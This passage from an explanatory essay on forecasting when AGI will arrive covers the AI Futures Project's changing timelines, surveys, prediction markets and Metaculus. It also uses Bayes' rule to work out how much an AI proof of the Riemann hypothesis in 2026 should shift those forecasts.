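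Lifland and colleagues also offer a simple version of their forecast based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated in August that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. If the doubling time is 3.5 months, which is the team's adjusted reading of surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date becomes November 2027. If the doubling time is five months but uplift in August was only 1.2, it becomes the spring of 2029. The forecast depends on how fast employees believe they work, which people often misjudge.

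The group became famous for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence in the course of 2027. Its forecasts have moved a good deal since then, in both directions:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
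| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The December 2025 forecasts came from a new model and gave much later dates than the scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario predicted. Scores on a leading coding benchmark had risen more slowly than expected, and they had overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers in early 2025. OpenAI's revenue had grown slightly faster than predicted. They also acknowledged an error in a graph of time horizons they had originally shared. Actual horizons had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of the corrected one.

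By April the dates had moved about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave several reasons, including that METR's new task set implied faster growth and that new models had stayed on the fast trend. Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the 80 percent time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. That change in his judgement moved the date earlier even though no measurement of AI had changed.

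The August update added uplift and revenue to time horizons as ways to estimate when coding would be automated. All three gave similar dates, which the team found somewhat encouraging. The observed pace of progress now seemed to be 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's.

The largest change followed METR's investigation of Anthropic. Five days after it appeared, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used it to calculate that AI was already making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, Kokotajlo's forecast, the team's most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance of that happening by November. Every author now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. By this they meant AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human ones working without AI. They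 also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. That is close to AGI on most economic definitions that leave out physical labour.

They reached these dates in several ways. They extended recent trends linearly or exponentially, which gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. They also filtered the simulated futures from their full model, keeping only those in which AI's contribution matched METR's estimate. The median date among those was February 2027, but it became later when they also required the contribution to have been small in May.

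The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them start from the same few facts about Anthropic. Filtering the simulations also meant relying on a small share of them, from a model that had just made a bad prediction. Even in Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4 percent of the simulated futures had fitted the observation. The team looked for an explanation but reached no strong conclusion. A forecaster in this position has to decide whether to distrust the model or the observation, and METR's own estimate had a wide margin of error.

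Others drew milder conclusions from the same report. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In February, Thomas Kwa of METR had published a simpler model, with only eight parameters, which predicted that 99 percent of AI research would be automated by around 2032. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that the most alarmed forecasters belong to a small circle and that many of their premises remain hotly contested. When people in such a circle all move their dates in the same week after reading the same document, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the document itself.

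### Surveys, markets and forecasting sites

Surveys avoid relying on one small group. The most recent large one as of early 2026 was conducted in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025. It asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and the median answer was 2047, down from 2060 a year earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes these results and their limits. The respondents had not seen reasoning models or AI's mathematical results of 2026.

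The same researchers gave a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour, 69 years after the date they gave for machines being able to do every task better than people. Some delay makes sense, since employers have to adopt the machines and the law may require a person in some jobs. But Sarma and colleagues report that rewording the same question can also move the answers by 10 to 15 years. Knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting it, and most respondents had probably never worked out a date before someone asked them.

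Forecasting sites such as Metaculus let people revise their estimates at any time and keep a record of who was right. By 2025, typical estimates there for AGI had fallen from about 50 years away to about five. Nobody can yet check these estimates. A weather forecaster who says "70 percent" hundreds of times can count how often it rained, but AGI will arrive at most once. People who forecast elections well may not forecast AGI well. The sites must also choose a precise test for AGI, and AI can pass it without having the abilities that people meant to ask about.

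Financial markets give people a stronger incentive to be right. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, says that those who, like him, think AI is a normal technology prefer market indicators to charts of AI's abilities or the views of people in the industry. They expect AI to change the economy over a long period, as electricity did, and want to see a revolution in prices and employment before they believe one is happening. But some market indicators support shorter timelines. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April that Anthropic's annualised revenue had kept growing tenfold each year, and extrapolating revenue was one of the methods the AI Futures Project used to reach its early dates. Investors can also expect enormous profits without expecting AGI, so a high share price does not show that they expect it.

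### Judging from what is missing

Other forecasters start from an ability that current systems lack and estimate how long it will take to develop. TsviBT's argument about new concepts and the sceptics' argument about continual learning both take this approach. Cotra also took it in early 2026, when estimating a 10 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year. Cotra could find no solid trend that ruled this out, but thought AI still needed a surprising amount of progress in research judgement and creativity.

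Forecasting from a theory of what current AI is missing is the only method that involves checking whether a trend measures the right thing. For example, no one could have told from the steady rise in chess programs' ratings that the programs would never do anything but play chess. But such a theory seldom provides a date, and developers may find a way around the obstacle it identifies. Few people alive understood the Riemann hypothesis better than Tao. Mowshowitz reports that Tao's forecast for it was 2050 and that he thought it needed "something beyond current AI".

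### Who expected the Riemann proof

Tao was not alone. Metaculus users expected a proof around 2035, and as recently as July their forecast had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz considers it slightly unfair to treat these as current predictions, because many users don't update their numbers, but he thinks even a fresh forecast would have been nowhere near 2026. When someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05 percent and called anything above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated. It later acknowledged that its biggest mistake was ignoring why someone would ask.

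A few people correctly predicted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt at even odds that a proof would appear by the end of 2026, and won $200. Even odds were generous to Litt, who could easily have hedged by betting on a proof elsewhere, and who came within six weeks of winning. On 20 July 2026 an X user called Myk wrote that the hypothesis would be proved on 21 November, the day the Lean and Mathlib organisations confirmed the proof. When thousands of people post predictions, somebody will get the date right by luck. Myk's was hardly a serious forecast, since the same post predicted that AI would overturn Gödel's theorems in February 2027.

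After the proof, some forecasts moved sharply the other way. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, asks roughly whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Mowshowitz reports that real-money markets raised the chance of a resolution before 2028 from 5 percent to more than 50 percent within about a week. The odds rose from 1:19 to better than 1:1. To justify that change by itself, the Riemann proof would have to be more than 19 times as likely if P versus NP were going to be resolved before 2028 as if it were not. Mowshowitz thinks the market overreacted, but also that 5 percent had been too low.

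### Working out the size of the update

Bayes' rule determines how large such a change should be. Suppose that before the proof someone gave a 30 percent chance of AGI within three years. They then need to estimate how likely the proof was if AGI is that near, say 10 percent, and how likely it was if AGI is not, say 2 percent.

Of 1,000 possible worlds that fit what this person knew, AGI is near in 300 and further off in 700. The proof appears in 10 percent of the first group, or 30 worlds, and in 2 percent of the second, or 14 worlds. Once the proof appears, the person knows that they live in one of these 44 worlds. AGI is near in 30 of them, so the new probability that AGI is near is about 68 percent.

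Now suppose the person had followed the unit distance result, the October release and the progress on the zeros of the zeta function. They already knew that AI was extremely good at mathematics, so they might have put the chance of a proof at 15 percent if AGI was near and 10 percent if it was not. The proof then appears in 45 of the 300 worlds where AGI is near and in 70 of the 700 where it is not. The new probability that AGI is near is 45 out of 115, or 39 percent.

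The second person thought the proof more likely in both cases but learned less from it, because the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two chances. That ratio was 5 for the first person and 1.5 for the second. Even an astonishing result is weak evidence about AGI if it would be nearly as likely in a world where AGI is far away.

But the second person's 30 percent should already include the earlier results. Suppose they held 30 percent in January and thought the discoveries of the summer and autumn were, together, twice as likely if AGI is near as if it is not. Their forecast should have risen to 46 percent by October, and the proof would then raise it to 56 percent. Someone who kept their forecast unchanged in November because the summer had already shown what AI could do, but who had not changed it in the summer either, has left out most of the evidence.

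These inputs are judgments that depend largely on what a person thinks AGI still requires. Somebody who believes that the remaining obstacles are continual learning and work that nobody can score would think AI almost as likely to prove the Riemann hypothesis if those obstacles last for decades as if they are overcome sooner. If that person puts the chances at 8 and 10 percent respectively, a proof raises their forecast only from 30 to 35 percent. Somebody who, like Wang, believes that one general ability lies behind both mathematics and office work will choose a much higher ratio between the two chances. Bayes' rule shows that they disagree about this ratio, but it can't determine who is right.

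### Reacting in advance

In December 2024, after OpenAI's o3 had greatly improved on earlier results on mathematics benchmarks, Yudkowsky asked people to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved the Riemann hypothesis. He wrote that they would predictably get that news one day, so they could feel that way now "instead of acting surprised LATER".

This view is partly right. Suppose that, among the thousand worlds, AI eventually proves the hypothesis in 95 percent of those where AGI is near and in 90 percent of the others. Learning that AI will prove it, but not when, then raises a 30 percent forecast that AGI is near to about 31 percent. Anyone who was sure in 2024 that the proof would come should already have included nearly all of that increase in their forecast.

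Most people, however, got the date badly wrong. In the first example, 956 of the 1,000 worlds have no proof in 2026, and AGI is near in 270 of those. A year without a proof should therefore have lowered the forecast that AGI is near only slightly, from 30 percent to 28. Mowshowitz gave much the same advice at the time, telling people to feel the shock at once, undo a little of it each day the expected date moved further away, and keep some for when the news arrived. He reports feeling only a small shock in November, since he had already felt most of it after earlier results.

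The same kind of arithmetic applies to Yudkowsky's point that people had named this problem beforehand. Suppose there are 500 famous open problems, and that within a certain period AI has a 3 percent chance of solving each one if AGI is near and a 1 percent chance if it is not. Even if AGI is not near, AI has a 99.3 percent chance of solving at least one of them (1 − 0.99^500). People who wait for a success and then decide that this problem was the important one therefore learn almost nothing, because they would nearly always have found one. If they choose a single problem in advance and AI solves it, that success is three times as likely when AGI is near, which raises a 30 percent forecast to 56 percent.

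So naming the problem does make its solution better evidence, although one could learn as much by counting how many of the 500 were solved. The record of people naming this problem is less clear-cut than Yudkowsky suggests. Williams traces part of the hypothesis's symbolic status to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI told to prove it converts the solar system into computing hardware. Bostrom was illustrating how a harmless-sounding goal could lead to disaster, and his example works whether or not the hypothesis is a test of how close AI is to general intelligence. Schwartz and Litt's bet is a better example, since it fixed the problem and the deadline two years ahead, but it was about mathematics, and neither of them had to say what a proof would imply for anything else.
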